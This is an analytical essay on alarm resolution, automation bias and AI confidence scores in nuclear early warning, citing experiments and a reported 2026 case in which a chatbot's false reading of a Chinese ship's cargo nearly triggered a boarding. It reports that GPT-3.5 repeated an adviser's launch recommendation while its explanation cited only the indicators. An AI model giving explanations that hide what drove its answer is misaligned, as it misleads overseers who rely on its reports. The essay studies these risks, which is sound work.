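In July 2012 three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, which stores uranium for weapons. They set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. Officers inside the storage building heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) opens with this case and argues that the alarm worked as designed, and that the failure was in its "resolution", the step in which a person decides what an alarm means.

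The officers at Y-12 did supply a base rate. Almost every earlier alarm had been false, and hammering usually means maintenance. But they judged the alarm and the hammering separately against that base rate. Together, at the same place and time, the two were much stronger evidence of a break-in than either alone.

Repeated false alarms make people trust an alarm less, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) cites experiments in which false alarms made people respond more slowly or not at all. In one of them, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of alarms that were real. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, so if half the alarms were real, they responded to about half.

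Matching takes account of the base rate but uses it poorly. Suppose 10% of alarms are real and an officer responds to one in ten, chosen without further evidence. The officer will catch only 10% of real attacks, and 90% of the responses will still be to false alarms. To tell real alarms from false ones, the officer needs evidence that differs between the two, such as a second sensor's data.

People also switch off alarms that annoy them. Cazares describes an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 where someone had silenced a radar-tracking system's warning sound because it beeped so often. The operator was looking away when the screen showed an approaching Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Dillon and colleagues report that the gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew.

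Cazares argues that developers can miss this problem because they judge a system by its hit rate and false-positive rate, while its operators notice how few of its alarms are real.

Officers would not learn to ignore a detector that met the standard in the running example, because it would raise only one false alarm in 9,000 years. They might instead trust it too much, having never seen it fail. Ignored alarms are a greater danger at the lower stages of warning, where alarms are common. In 1983 the American command posts held 255 conferences on possible threats, about five a week.

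It is also harder to measure how often people wrongly dismiss an alarm than how often the equipment sounds one. Dillon and colleagues note that engineers can usually estimate the equipment's rate from tests and mock attacks. Whether a guard dismisses an alarm depends on how the guard interprets it after months of false alarms, and a guard who suspects a test may behave differently.

### Reliance on a confident adviser

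An AI system that gives a probability of attack offers officers a conclusion as well as an alarm, and they may accept that conclusion in place of their own. Psychologists call it "automation bias" when people rely too much on a machine's advice.

One crisis simulation put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. They worked through five invented confrontations between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. In each scenario, participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned what had happened. Some participants also received an assessment that the experimenter had written but attributed to an AI system trained on military data.

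In the fifth scenario the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Share who launched a first strike |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that had been reliable in the first four scenarios | 31.4% |
| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The assessment supposedly drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it contained no new evidence, but it still raised their estimates of the danger. Across the scenarios, people tended to strike once they put the chance of a launch above about 61%, so anyone who accepted the 67% estimate had reason to strike.

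The experiment is small. Judging from the percentages, about 11 people launched in the group with the reliable adviser and 3 in the group without one, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so participants may simply have deferred as they would to any adviser with a good record. Real officers would probably be more careful about launching, but they might also have seen the software work well for years instead of in four scenarios.

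It is encouraging that a single obvious mistake by the adviser during training removed the effect. The cry-wolf effect was useful here because the warning was false. The experiment did not test people on a true warning, so it cannot show whether the same training would make them dismiss one.

Replacing the human reader with a second AI model might not help. The experimenter ran the same test on two old language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, ten times per condition. Neither launched in the fifth scenario without advice. With the reliable adviser, GPT-4 launched in four of the ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators and did not mention the advice, so a person reading its explanation could have mistaken a repeat of the adviser's opinion for an independent one.

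Other experiments have varied the confidence figure itself. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict incomes with the help of a model. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their decisions were no more accurate overall, apparently because they had little information the model lacked. A warning officer can improve on a good score only with separate information, such as what a radar station reports by telephone.

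Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave people AI confidence figures that were deliberately wrong. People relied too much on an overconfident system and too little on an underconfident one, and they had trouble noticing that the figures were off. When the researchers gave them information about the system's calibration, people noticed more often and relied less on the overconfident system, but they also began to reject good advice.

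So people mostly adopt an overconfident figure unless something exposes it, and little in missile warning would. Suppose software issues a 90% warning once every six years on average, and these warnings are almost always false. About 60% of officers on a three-year posting would never see one. Lower scores are about as hard to check. If the software gave 30 events a year a 1% chance each of being an attack, there would be a 5% chance of no attack in ten years even if the scores were right. Officers would therefore need about ten years without an attack to reject the 1% figure with 95% confidence, even if the true figure were one in a million.

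### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

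A special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. According to Lillis and Cohen, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust, and sent it out. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

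CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore rests on the four sources, and the claim that war was close is one person's judgement.

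Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot nearly misled the military under direct human supervision. The analyst who first read its answer accepted it. The report's standard format then hid the weakness of the evidence from everyone else, because it didn't show that the central claim came from a chatbot. The people who caught the mistake did so by checking the evidence behind the report, much as officers in June 1980 checked the sensors when their screens showed missiles.

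How reassuring this is depends on why the officials looked again. A routine check would probably catch the next false report too, while a check that followed one person's hunch might not. The officials also had time to check, because a ship takes hours or days to reach port, whereas a missile from a nearby submarine arrives in about twelve minutes.

The Pentagon's planned fusion software would similarly combine different kinds of intelligence into one alert. Lillis and Cohen report that different parts of the US government use different AI tools, with no common standard for verifying the tools' output. Several of their sources said that young analysts are more likely to trust the tools uncritically, and that AI has added to the pressure to produce reports quickly.

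### A perfect record with few cases

The best argument for relying on people is that they have stopped every false alarm of nuclear attack so far. Petrov doubted the alarm because of the size of the reported attack, and the officers of June 1980 noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the displays disagreed. No designer had programmed those checks. People can also notice when a system behaves oddly in a way nobody foresaw, which is the kind of failure testing is least likely to find.

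But the record contains only eight serious cases: the six American threat assessment conferences of 1977–1983, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Eight successes out of eight are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. Counting all 999 American conferences on possible threats in those seven years lowers the upper limit to 0.3%, but most of those were probably easy to dismiss. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to a full nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

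In the running example, false threat assessment conferences were about 7,700 times too frequent. To compensate, officers could accept only about one false alarm in 7,700 as real, and would still have to accept every real alarm. Showing from experience that their error rate on false alarms was this low would take about 23,000 false alarms without a mistake.

Several officers together can reject more false alarms than one can alone. If three officers must agree and each wrongly accepts one false alarm in 20, all three accept only one in 8,000, provided their errors are independent. Their errors won't be independent if all three read the same confidence score. Each extra officer can also reject a real alarm. If each does so 5% of the time, all three accept only 86% of real ones.

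Human checks have also failed outside nuclear warning. Messmer notes that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea for incoming anti-ship missiles. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship fired at two of them within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A legal officer gave the first clear warning from outside the ship after noticing that one of the supposed missiles was marked as friendly on the display.

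Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing real missiles at ships in that sea for a year. The crew was right to think an attack was likely, but this expectation also made it easier to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Officers in a nuclear crisis would be in the same position.

Messmer writes that AI could recognise patterns faster than a person can, giving leaders more time to decide. A former White House official argues more broadly in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command and will greatly improve early warning, as long as the president still decides whether to launch. But Nazir and Imtiaz, in an article published by the Irregular Warfare Center, argue that militaries are building AI to shorten the time between detection and decision, which removes the margin that Petrov had.

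One minute more or less for checking an alarm affects how many false alarms are explained in time. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40% of false alarms remain unexplained after the three minutes that American leaders have to respond to an apparent submarine-launched missile. The share falls to about 32% with one more minute and rises to about 56% with one minute less. Faster software therefore helps only if commanders give the time it saves to the people checking the alarm.

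### Proposals for improving the check

Most official commitments protect human control of the final decision. According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the US defence act for 2025 bars AI from undermining nuclear safeguards and still requires positive human action for the president's decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch. Neither commitment would stop a president from basing a decision on a false AI warning.

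The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security non-profit, interviewed 32 experts for a report on this problem. NTI (2025) raises the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less reliable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also warns that people who often work with AI may stop monitoring it closely, and wants decision-makers to have tools for assessing the AI's conclusions. Such tools could show a warning officer which sensors contributed to a score, what base rate the software used, and how often similar scores had been right.

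The order in which an officer sees information may also matter. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists searched each image before they could see the software's marks on suspicious spots. A warning centre could ask an officer to record a judgement from the sensor data before showing the officer the AI score. This would take time, so it might be impractical for a missile fired from close to the coast.

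NTI's main proposal is the fail-safe review, a periodic and independent examination of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A country can carry one out without negotiating with its rivals. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, Congress required such a review in a 2022 defence act, and the reviewers finished it in 2024. NTI and its partners have since held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

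NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for new reviews that cover AI. It argues that AI casts doubt on three assumptions that earlier reviews may have made: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also recommends that reviewers look beyond launch decisions to intelligence analysis and other support work. The Chinese ship case shows why, since the error began with an analyst's question to a chatbot, outside any weapons system.

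The U.S. Senate bill *WARP Act of 2026* (2026) would require the defence secretary to begin assessing by August 2027 how AI use affects the skills of military personnel. Officers who rarely read raw sensor data might lose the ability to tell when an AI summary of it is wrong.

Reviewers could measure some of this in exercises by giving officers false warnings with high AI scores and real attacks with low ones, and counting how often each misled them. A few hundred trials would be enough to reveal a failure rate of several per cent, but far too few to establish a rate of one in 7,700. The results would also probably underestimate how often officers miss attacks, because officers expect an attack in an exercise, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that they would miss more on an ordinary night.
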